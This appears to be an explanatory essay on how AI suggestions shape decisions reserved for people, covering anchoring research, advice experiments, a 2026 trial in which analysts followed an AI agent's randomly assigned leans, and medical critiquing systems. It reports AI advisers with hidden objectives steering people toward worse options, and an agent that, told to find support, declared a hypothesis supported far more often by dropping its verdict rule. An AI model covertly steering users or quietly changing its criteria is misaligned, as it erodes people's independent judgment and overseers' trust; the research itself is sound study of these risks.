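# How AI Suggestions Affect Decisions Reserved for People, and When to Withhold Them

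## What a reserved judgment is and how a suggestion can change it

A reserved judgment is a decision that a workflow, a rule or a law assigns to a person even though an AI system does the surrounding work of gathering and sorting the material. Often the system also offers something that looks like an answer, such as a score or a draft verdict. Pre-drafting means supplying the content of a reserved judgment before the person has formed it. How much this matters depends on how much it changes people's decisions and on why the decision was reserved for a person.

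Suppose a company receives 120 applications for a bookkeeping job. An AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) reads them, checks the qualifications, summarizes each candidate and assembles a file. A manager reads the file and decides whom to hire. The agent has no formal say in the decision, but it can shape the outcome in at least five ways.

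The most visible suggestions are a recommendation at the top of the file ("hire candidate B") and a prefilled field. If the agent has already entered a 7 in the hiring form's box for suitability out of ten, the manager can agree by doing nothing but has to act to disagree. Ranking is easier to miss. A manager with half an hour will probably read the first few summaries closely and skim the rest, so the candidate in ninth place gets less attention even if nobody thinks of the order as advice. The agent may also choose which candidates appear at all. If it forwards five of 120 applications, it has in effect rejected the other 115, and the manager cannot disagree about someone whose name is not in the file. The wording of the summaries can also influence the manager, since "left two jobs within a year" and "completed two fixed-term contracts" can both be true of the same CV.

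A company can leave the suitability box blank, withhold the recommendation and shuffle the order. Selection and framing are harder to remove, because the manager wanted something shorter than 120 applications and every summary leaves things out. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, makes a similar point about scientists who ask AI for feedback on grant proposals. A neuroscientist can tell when a comment gets the science wrong, but it takes a different skill to notice that one's whole sense of the problem has shifted. Requarth also describes an experiment in which people received slanted autocomplete suggestions while writing essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the slant, most of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and warning them beforehand made no difference.

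### Why leave a decision to a person?

There are four usual reasons, and a suggestion damages each of them differently.

The manager may be there to catch the agent's mistakes. This works only to the extent that the manager and the agent make mistakes on different files, and a manager who starts from the agent's answer will tend to repeat its errors.

Or the manager may know things that the agent does not. Perhaps the senior bookkeeper is about to resign, so the new hire will have to close the monthly accounts alone. A visible recommendation need not hurt here, and it may help if the manager can see what the agent took into account and add what it missed. It does harm when it looks so finished that the manager has no occasion to mention the resignation.

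Some choices depend on values. For example, a firm might have to choose between an experienced candidate who will probably leave in two years and a beginner who would need training but might stay for ten. Even completely accurate information about the candidates can leave that choice open. Evidence that AI advice makes people more accurate has little bearing on such a choice, since there is no correct answer. A lean, the option an AI agent favours when several are defensible, can settle the matter without anyone weighing the two sides.

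Finally, the company may want someone who answers for the decision: who can explain to a rejected candidate what counted against them, and who takes the blame if the explanation is poor. People can answer for decisions they took on advice, and ministers and surgeons do so constantly. But a manager who signed a score without forming a view has no reasons to give except the agent's. (Some laws go further and test whether a person took a real part in the decision.)

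If none of the four applies, reserving the judgment for a person protects little. For example, a person doesn't need to check whether an application is missing a postcode, and requiring a signature on that check mostly adds delay.

Ai2, a research institute, interviewed 17 scientists in 2026 for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Their worries included both errors and answerability. Several check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis, a problem similar to that of the missing candidates in hiring, and about who is answerable for an AI-assisted finding. One researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing in getting it, a concern that is less obvious in hiring. The interviews can show what some scientists from an existing network want to keep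 for themselves, but experiments are needed to find out how well they would judge with an AI's answer in front of them.

### Anchoring

The oldest relevant experiments concern anchoring, the pull of a value or answer seen first on a later judgment. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for groups that got a 10 and 45 for groups that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Researchers often express such results as an anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors, which here is 20/55,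 or about 36%.

People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. The first group's median guess was 2,250 and the second's was 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward, but not nearly far enough. If a designer has people record their own answers before they see the AI's, those first guesses are anchors too, and may be bad ones.

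Professional experience gives only limited protection against being swayed by a suggested figure. In the 1980s Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to appraise a house, and varied the listing price they saw. By Requarth's account, the agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, followed the listing price as heavily as the students did. He reports that the students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and the neighbourhood. But a column on interest.co.nz, describing what looks like the same experiment, says that most of the lay people denied it too: 63% of them said the price had not influenced them, compared with 81% of the agents. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reported an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students, so experience seems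 to have helped a little there.

The agents had some reason to move towards the listing price, because sellers usually know something about what their house is worth. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), legal professionals' sentencing decisions moved towards a demand that they had produced themselves by throwing dice, so the demand carried no information about the right sentence.

The order of presentation also seems to matter. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) gave 289 people estimation questions of the same kind, with some background information and an anchor that was clearly too high or too low. The anchor pulled estimates more strongly when people saw it before the background than when they saw it after. This is a reason to put the agent's score on the last page of the hiring file, if the file must include it.

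### Anchoring, automation bias and good reasons

Suppose the agent proposes a starting salary of £38,000 for a bookkeeper and the manager settles on £37,500. The manager may have thought the matter through but started from £38,000 and adjusted too little. This is anchoring, which doesn't require trust in the agent, since even a random number can have the same effect. Or the manager may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and never looked up what the firm's other bookkeepers earn. A third possibility is that the agent attached a salary survey the manager hadn't seen, and the manager changed the figure they had in mind because the survey supports one near £38,000. This is justified persuasion, as is deferring to a tool that one knows from its record to be more accurate than oneself on the question.

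The salary is the same whether the cause is anchoring, automation bias or a response to good reasons, so it takes an experiment to tell them apart. Researchers can test for anchoring by checking whether a random or plainly irrelevant number still changes people's judgments. To test for automation bias, they can give people a wrong answer alongside evidence that it is wrong, and record who checks the evidence. People who respond to good reasons should accept sound advice more often than unsound advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A design that reduces one can easily increase the other.

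Real cases are often hard to classify. Requarth mentions a study in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the image. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, which would be automation bias. But we can't tell from a drop in detection how the readers searched, and six people is a small group.

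### The advice experiment

Psychologists measure the effect of advice with a standard procedure, the judge-adviser system. A doctoral thesis from Durham University, *Some influences upon revisions of judgment*, sets out how it usually runs. The experimenter assigns participants at random to be judges or advisers. The judge often makes a first estimate, then receives the adviser's, and then gives a final estimate, which is the judge's responsibility alone. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

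weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. The weight in this example is 0.5 whether the true answer was 40 or 60, so it measures how much the advice influenced the person but not whether that influence helped.

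Human advisers usually have a modest influence. The thesis reports a "token shift" of 20 to 30% towards the advice. If two people are equally good judges and guess independently, averaging their guesses would mean a shift of 50%, so by that standard people rely too little on each other. One explanation is that judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but cannot see the adviser's. People also take advice for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as wanting to share accountability for the outcome or to avoid seeming to dismiss help. The wish to share accountability is a problem when a decision was reserved to make one person answerable for it.

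Computing the weight of advice requires a first estimate, which is missing if the hiring manager sees the agent's figure before thinking of one. Researchers then have to compare groups. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) compared judges who answered before receiving advice with judges who answered after. Each question had two options, such as whether 41% of American food spending goes to supermarkets or to restaurants, and the adviser recommended one.

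Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, made a similar comparison using numerical answers. They asked students at the University of Waterloo to date 100 historical events. In the first experiment, with 120 students, each adviser's guesses went to two people, one who had already guessed and one who had not. The median gap between a person's date and the adviser's was 50 years for people who guessed first and 10 years for people who saw the adviser's date first.

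This is not a mistake in itself, since another person's guess is evidence and using it is sensible. So Koehler and Beauregard also drew an interval around the adviser's date and asked everyone how likely it was to contain the true year. By then both groups had seen the same advice and should have trusted it equally. People who had guessed first gave the interval a 48.1% chance on average, and people who had seen the advice first gave it 53.1%. The interval contained the true year 18.5% of the time. Koehler and Beauregard propose that the advice had influenced what people took to be their own view, and that the resulting match then looked like confirmation.

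In a third, more direct test, the researchers told people who had seen the advice to write down what they would have guessed without it. Their guesses were a median of 20 years from the adviser's date, compared with 55 for people who had not seen the advice. Telling people to set the advice aside therefore only partly recovered their independent answers. The effect on confidence was small, about five percentage points in the first experiment and three in the second, and the advisers were fellow students with no claim to expertise. For anyone who plans to show a reviewer the AI's answer and then ask for an independent opinion, the failure to reconstruct an independent guess is more troubling than the effect on confidence.

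However, an independent answer is not always better. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), students estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other people's guesses. One group knew the food and made an estimate before seeing five guesses. The other group saw only a letter in place of the food's name, and six guesses from people who had known what it was. The group that did not know the food had an average error of 66.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for the informed group. Advice had helped the informed students, whose first estimates were off by 91.2, but they kept those estimates unchanged in 52.5% of cases and were more confident than the other group. Simply averaging the six numbers would have reduced the error to about 55.

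Informed students still did worse in a second study that did not have them write down a first estimate, at 76.0 against 66.1, so writing one down does not seem to explain the result. Knowing the food was enough to make them favour guesses near their own hunch. When a question has a right answer and the advice is decent, a person's prior view can make their judgment worse. This is weak grounds for concluding that the hiring manager should defer to the agent. Six people's errors partly cancel out, which cannot happen with a single recommendation, and a manager who knew nothing about the candidates could add nothing that the agent lacked.

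### What an independent reviewer adds

Independence matters because two judgments catch more errors than one only if they are wrong on different cases. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 applications into "interview" and "reject" and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who doesn't see the agent's answers gets 20% wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Whenever the two disagree, a senior colleague checks the application and gets it right. Now suppose the same reviewer sees the agent's answers first, accepts them without question for half of the applications, and judges the other half as before.

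| Invented figures, 1,000 files | Reviewer has not seen the answer | Reviewer has seen the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that the reviewer disputes (of 100) | 80 | 40 |
| Agent's correct answers that the reviewer disputes (of 900) | 180 | 90 |
| Disagreements for the colleague to settle | 260 | 130 |
| Errors left after the colleague has settled them | 20 | 60 |
| Errors left if the reviewer's answer simply stands | 200 | 150 |

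The reviewer who has seen the answers accepts 50 of the 100 errors without checking them and catches 80% of the other 50, so 60 errors remain instead of 20. In general, if the agent's error rate is *a*, the reviewer's is *r*, and the reviewer accepts the agent's answer without checking it in a share *s* of files, the remaining error rate is *a* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*). Here that is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06.

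The agent alone makes 100 errors. In the bottom row, there is no colleague to settle disagreements, and the reviewer's verdict replaces the agent's. An independent reviewer who is weaker than the agent then doubles the number of errors, while one who goes along with the agent adds fewer errors. Independence helps when someone uses the disagreements, which requires time to settle 260 of them.

The reviewer's independence also has to be real. A reviewer who has never seen the agent's verdict but works from the agent's summary may be misled by the same phrase that misled the agent. If the reviewer repeats 60 of the agent's 100 errors as a result, those 60 go uncorrected, the same number as when the reviewer saw the agent's answer. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that overlapping inputs make people more confident but their predictions less accurate.

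### Why agreement proves little

In the invented example, the independent reviewer agrees with the agent on 740 files, and the reviewer who has seen the agent's answers agrees on 870. A company that treated agreement as a sign of quality would choose the second arrangement, which lets three times as many errors through. In research on human advisers, Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) likewise note that sources with dependent errors usually agree with each other more and are less accurate (*Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*).

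An agreement rate of 87% also doesn't prove that the reviewer has stopped thinking. A very good reviewer who never saw the agent's answers and got only 3.75% of the files wrong would agree with the agent just as often as one who accepted its answers on half the files without judging them. Agreement on a single file is even weaker evidence, and asking the reviewer doesn't help much either, given what the estate agents said about the listing price.

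Telling the two reviewers apart requires more than their final answers. One way is to record each reviewer's judgment before the suggestion appears, and another is to plant errors in the file. A third is to assign the suggestion at random, as researchers did with an AI agent's preferences in a 2026 trial with analysts. If decisions follow a randomly assigned preference, the preference influenced them, whatever reasons people give afterwards.

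## The trial in which analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

In a 2026 trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomly assigned an AI agent a side on a series of judgment calls, and the professional analysts who worked with the agent mostly ended up on the side it had been assigned. Companies that hand an analysis to an AI agent usually assume that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while a person still makes the decisions that matter, and the trial tested that assumption. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, was published in October 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also describes the trial in a post, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

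### The farming cooperative

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the board required the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%. The analysts received observational data, which made the question hard because farms that sign up for advice may differ from those that don't. They had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

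The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to make four analytical decisions before reaching the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
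| Farms that the assessment covers | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Yield per hectare makes sense for a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per unit of cost for one that is short of money. Equal weights treat a smallholder and a large estate alike, which suits a board that cares about its members better than one that cares about total output. More data would not settle these choices, because they depend partly on what the cooperative wants.

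A separate coin flip set the agent's lean for each participant and each decision, including the recommendation. The researchers put the lean into the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the participants could not see. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent influenced participants by "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

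### What the coin flips changed

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent preferred 86% of the time. The agent's preferences were assigned at random, so participants who ignored them would have matched them about half the time.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the result as an effect of 72 percentage points. If the leans worked equally well in both directions, then about 86% of the analysts whose agent favoured option A chose A, and about 14% of those whose agent favoured B did so anyway. The gap between the groups is 72 points. In general, when the two groups are the same size,

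agreement = (1 + effect) / 2

and (1 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.86.

The agent's preference had a much smaller effect on the recommendation. Recommendations shifted by 17 points when the agent favoured rolling out the service rather than ending it, which corresponds to 58 or 59% agreement with the agent. The p-value was 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But each person made only one recommendation and four analytical decisions, so the researchers had about 50 observations of recommendations and 200 of analytical decisions. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

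The researchers also looked for analysts whose recommendation conflicted with their own estimate, such as those who recommended ending a service they had just found to clear the board's threshold. The agent's lean raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 points, but with a p-value of 0.110, this increase too could be due to chance.

In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that by letting the agent handle technicalities, the analysts also gave up some control over the recommendation.

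These results are compatible because the analytical decisions determine the estimate, and the estimate largely determines the recommendation. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the advisers persuade farms to use more fertilizer, which raises the harvest per hectare by 5% and the cost per hectare by 6%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a gain of 5%, which clears the threshold, and recommends the service. An analyst who measures yield per unit of cost finds a loss of about 1%, since 1.05/1.06 is roughly 0.99, and recommends ending it. Neither analyst needs encouragement from the agent at the last step, because the coin flip about the measure has already determined the recommendation. The coin flip about the recommendation therefore has little effect.

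The 82% figure deserves some caution. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, the prediction was right for only about ten more people than guessing would have been, and a prediction from four inputs can fit so few cases partly by luck. But the mechanism is hardly surprising. It matters for any company that reserves only the final decision for a person, because a manager who makes the recommendation alone but lets the agent choose the measure may have very little control over the decision.

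### Who took a side first

On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. According to KIberblick, the researchers think many participants had no opinion yet at that point. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. So in many cases the agent supplied a judgment where the participant had none, rather than overturning one.

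Some participants did take a side before the agent spoke, and when the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. This was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. The 60% is probably based on few cases, though. If the agent spoke first on 77% of some 200 decisions, the participant spoke first on at most 46, and the agent would have disagreed on around half of those.

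The trial wasn't designed to distinguish whether the analysts were anchored, trusted the agent too much, or responded to good reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether they "were persuaded or went along". The agent's arguments were honest, but they all favoured one side. An analyst who hears three good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and none for the alternative, can respond sensibly to each and still end up with the preference the agent was randomly assigned.

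### What the analysts noticed

After the task, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that nobody guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and that those who followed the agent's preference every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

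The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it first appears. People justifying a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they got them. An economist who learned about difference-in-differences from a colleague would not mention the colleague in a report to the board. Since 52% of participants saw the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, the other 48% gave the agent at least equal credit. So at least a third of participants seem to have acknowledged the agent's part when giving a rating but left it out of their explanations.

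If the board of the cooperative read only the explanations, it would see a confident analyst with sensible reasons and no sign that a different coin flip would probably have produced a different report. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A mandatory disclosure statement would have the same weakness, since analysts can disclose only the influence they noticed.

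In a related experiment, some AI advisers pushed people towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the study, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend, and rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants still called the adviser with the hidden objective helpful, as did 78.9% when it also used established influence tactics.

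Unlike those participants, who ended up with worse preferences, the analysts did not necessarily end up with worse decisions. This limits how much harm we can infer from the Anthropic trial. It also makes the influence harder to detect. A person can eventually discover that a fitness tracker locks them into a subscription, but an analyst who chose yield per hectare made no mistake that could later reveal the influence.

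### How far the result extends

The researchers told the agent to take a side and argue for it. Ordinary agents have no such instruction, which is the most obvious reason to expect a smaller effect in normal use. But an agent without that instruction is not neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

An agent's preferences can also vary with the subject in ways that its user would struggle to predict. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical numbers under different labels. In one task, the agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. They were most likely to conclude that it did when the exposure was labelled alcohol, less likely when it had no name, and least likely when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination.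 The same pattern appeared with data on election fraud and on military conflict. Yang points out that using background knowledge is not always a defect, and it's reasonable to find a link between alcohol and throat cancer more plausible. But people often delegate an analysis to find out what a particular dataset shows, and they can't tell from the record of the decision which beliefs the agent brought to it.

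Ordinary agents have preferences, but we don't know how hard they argue for them. An agent that uses yield per hectare without comment may influence an analyst less than one that argues for it at length, or it may influence them more if the analyst never notices that there was a choice.

A second limitation matters more for deciding when to withhold suggestions. Every agent in the trial had a preference, so the 72-point gap combines the effects of two opposite preferences, and we can't tell what the analysts would have chosen without either. If half of them would have chosen yield per hectare anyway, each preference changed the choices of about 36 analysts in 100. If 80% would have chosen it anyway, an agent that favoured it changed about 6 in 100 and an agent that opposed it changed about 66. A third group, whose agent did the coding and offered no preference, would have shown which was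 the case and how much of the influence a company can remove by telling its agent not to offer one.

The participants also had unusually little knowledge of their own to draw on. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An analyst who had spent ten years at the cooperative might know that half the members rent their land by the hectare, and would then have a reason to resist the agent's preference. However, IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, though with 50 people such comparisons can detect only large differences.

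Stakes may also matter. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, was not surprised by the result and described the task as fairly low in stakes and neutral in values. Lasser hypothesizes that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the bias fits their own. If so, the effect should shrink when an analyst has strong views about the programme under study, or will lose their job if the advice turns out badly. The trial can't test this because it used only one task, with synthetic data.

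Finally, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. An effect of 72 points would appear under almost any reasonable analysis, so the late registration is more of a concern for borderline results, such as the one on recommendations.

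### What the agent was good for

The study also contains evidence in the agent's favour. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI, down from 90 without it.

This comparison is less reliable than the main result. All 50 participants in the trial worked with the agent, and the coin flips determined only which side it took. The people without AI were outside that randomization, and IT之家 does not describe any random assignment between working with the agent and working without it. The people without AI may have been less skilled, less motivated, or different in some other way. Still, it would take quite a large difference between the groups to explain a drop from 55% to 6%.

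In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they completed less of the test. This need not conflict with the Anthropic trial, where experience did not reliably protect analysts from following the agent's leans. Expertise helps people notice invalid solutions, but the leans in that trial did not make solutions invalid.

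If even half of the drop in serious errors is real, a cooperative that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would lose more than it gained. Its analysts would decide more independently what to measure, but many of their calculations would be wrong. A company can instead keep using the agent and withhold only the agent's preference. The agent could still repair a regression, but it would list two measures of productivity and let the analyst choose. It is not known whether analysts would then keep most of the gain in accuracy, because no group in the trial worked this way.

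### When many teams use the same model

A single analyst who follows a defensible preference does little harm, but the harm is greater when a board, a journal or a regulator treats several such analyses as independent evidence.

Imagine that ten teams study the cooperative's data separately, each with an agent that leans towards yield per hectare. If every team follows the lean 86% of the time, at least eight of the ten will choose the same measure in about 85% of such exercises. If every team flipped its own coin, that would happen only about 11% of the time. The board would see eight or nine teams in agreement and reasonably feel reassured, although most of the agreement came from one preference repeated ten times. (This borrows the 86% from an agent with orders to argue, and an ordinary lean may well have a weaker pull. Real analysts without an agent also share training and habits, so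 they would agree more often than coins do.)

IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, especially in reviews of AI safety. If the people evaluating a model rely on that same model, or a closely related one, to decide how to measure its behaviour, the review is less independent than it appears from the number of reviewers.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers used data that 73 human research teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each on the same task. Claude Code tried about 53 versions of the statistical model per run and Codex about 18, compared with about 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. By the researchers' measures, Codex's methods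 were as varied as the humans', and no statistical model from either agent exactly matched a human one.

Agents varied widely in the immigration study but made the same five choices in 91% of runs of the cooperative task, probably in part because the two studies counted different things. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every statistical model that an agent tried, whereas the cooperative task required the agent to choose one side of each question. An agent can run 53 regressions and still report the same one as its main result every time. The agents in the immigration study also had shared habits. Codex used ordinary least squares, the most common form of regression, in 95% of its runs. When the task called for combining six survey questions into one scale, both agents' results differed from the human results in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the scale from a more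 uniform set of questions.

The studies also differ on whether choices of method affect the conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. At Greenfields, the choices of method largely decided the recommendation. Both might be true, because in the immigration data most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero whichever method the analyst used, so the agents' outlook had less to change. An organization that wants to know whether its agent's preferences matter has to run the analysis both ways for each question.

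In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. It had left out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, rather than loosened it. A reviewer who compared only the estimates would have missed the change.

Conversely, a reviewer who looks for mistakes will miss a bias that produces none. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing ideological personas and the same research questions, and used a second AI model to reject analyses with serious methodological errors. This is a sensible safeguard against bad statistics, but such a reviewer would probably pass both an analysis based on yield per hectare and one based on yield per unit of cost, and the board still would not know why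 it had received the first.

### Formal and real authority

The analysts were in a position that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who lacks the information to judge a proposal will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could overrule them.

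In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss has less reason to study a question when the subordinate's proposals are good. If approving them unread already secures 90% of the value of a fully informed choice, studying the question can add at most the remaining 10%. This suggests that people will check AI agents less as the agents improve, and will often be right to. It also means that a company can't expect its staff to keep real authority just because they are in charge on the organization chart.

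The 50 analysts had formal authority over all five decisions, but a coin flip, which set the agent's lean, mostly determined the first four. In ordinary use, real authority lies partly with the laboratory that trained the model and partly with whoever writes the system prompt. Lasser considers how an organization could shift thousands of its employees' decisions in a chosen direction through their assistants' system prompts, even though each employee would remain free to decide otherwise.

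This also happens without AI. *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, an essay on governing AI agents, observes that a manager may formally own a process while a senior engineer controls the real bottleneck. Organizations routinely cope with such arrangements, partly because people know about them. The manager knows that the engineer prefers a certain supplier, remembers how that went last year, and can ask someone else. The analysts did not know that the agent had a preference, so they could not allow for it. On many decisions, they may not have noticed that they were delegating anything.

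Whether this is a problem depends on why the decision was reserved for the analysts. If the cooperative only wanted a competent analysis, it got one. If it wanted someone to weigh land against money on the members' behalf, nobody did. If it wanted someone who could answer for the result, it got that only in part. The analysts could give good reasons for their choice, but an analyst who never heard the case for the other measure can't tell the board why they rejected it. Turner similarly holds that people who put their name on an analysis should be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

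### Asking first or arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or present the strongest case for each option.

Having the agent ask for the analyst's view before giving its own would address the 77% of decisions on which the agent spoke first. It would also leave a record, so a company could see how often its analysts changed their minds and in which direction. But the trial gives some reason to doubt that asking first would protect the final decision. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, so if the agent asks and then argues for its own preference, asking may affect what is recorded more than what is decided. An analyst who is new to farming may also have no view worth recording.

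Having the agent argue both sides would more directly address the problem in the trial, where the arguments were honest but one-sided. Two arguments take longer to read, though, and an agent with a preference can still put the better-written case first. Numbers would be harder to slant. In the invented fertilizer example, the agent could report a gain of 5% on one measure and a loss of 1% on the other, and the analyst would see at once that the recommendation depends on the choice of measure. People can already ask for some of this. Turner thinks a carefully written file of standing instructions can get an agent to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick advises readers to note which way they lean before writing the prompt, and to record which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones they examined themselves.

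No analyst has time to do all of this for every decision. Alizadeh and colleagues compared statistical models on 174 decisions, and few people would want to form an independent view on each. According to KIberblick, the Anthropic researchers recommend that teams determine which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for those. At Greenfields, a good start would have been to find out which of the four analytical choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold and have the agent stop and ask about those.

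## Flight planning and medical critiquing systems that let the person propose first

In the early 1980s, medical expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) typically took in the facts about a patient and produced an answer. *ATTENDING* (Miller, 1983) describes a program of the same name that instead starts with a physician's plan for giving a patient an anaesthetic and comments on it. Perry Miller, who built the program in Yale's anaesthesiology department, objected that other systems in effect try to tell a physician what to do. He thought that doctors might accept a critique more readily, and that it might avoid some social, medical and legal drawbacks.

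### How a critiquing system differs from one that recommends

A recommending system needs a description of the problem and returns a solution. A critiquing system also needs the person's own solution, and returns comments on it.

Suppose a patient with asthma needs emergency surgery soon after a meal. A recommending system would compare the options and propose one, perhaps a general anaesthetic with a breathing tube, which the anaesthetist would accept or reject. With a critiquing system, the anaesthetist enters the patient's details and a plan. The program identifies the plan's risks for this patient, then checks whether another approach would reduce them and what new risks it would bring. If the plan is a general anaesthetic with a breathing tube, the program might warn that the tube will protect the lungs from stomach contents but could set off an asthma attack, and that a spinal anaesthetic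 would avoid the tube if the operation allows one. The anaesthetist then keeps or changes the plan.

The system can comment on risks and the trade-offs between them without giving a verdict. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) makes this discussion central to its method. The approach suits decisions with several defensible answers, such as the fictional farming cooperative's choice of a productivity measure.

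A critiquing system can also be useful when it covers very little. A program that covers only asthma can warn about asthma and leave the rest of the plan alone, whereas a program that chooses the whole anaesthetic has to cover everything that matters. But the anaesthetist has to know how little the program covers, or they could easily mistake a lack of comments for approval.

A critique can still steer people. If a program objects to every plan except the one its designers favour, its users will find that plan by trial and error. Miller's case for critiquing was also an argument about design, and supporting evidence had to come from elsewhere. At the time, ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching anaesthesia residents, who need to practise making plans anyway.

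### Three versions of a flight planner

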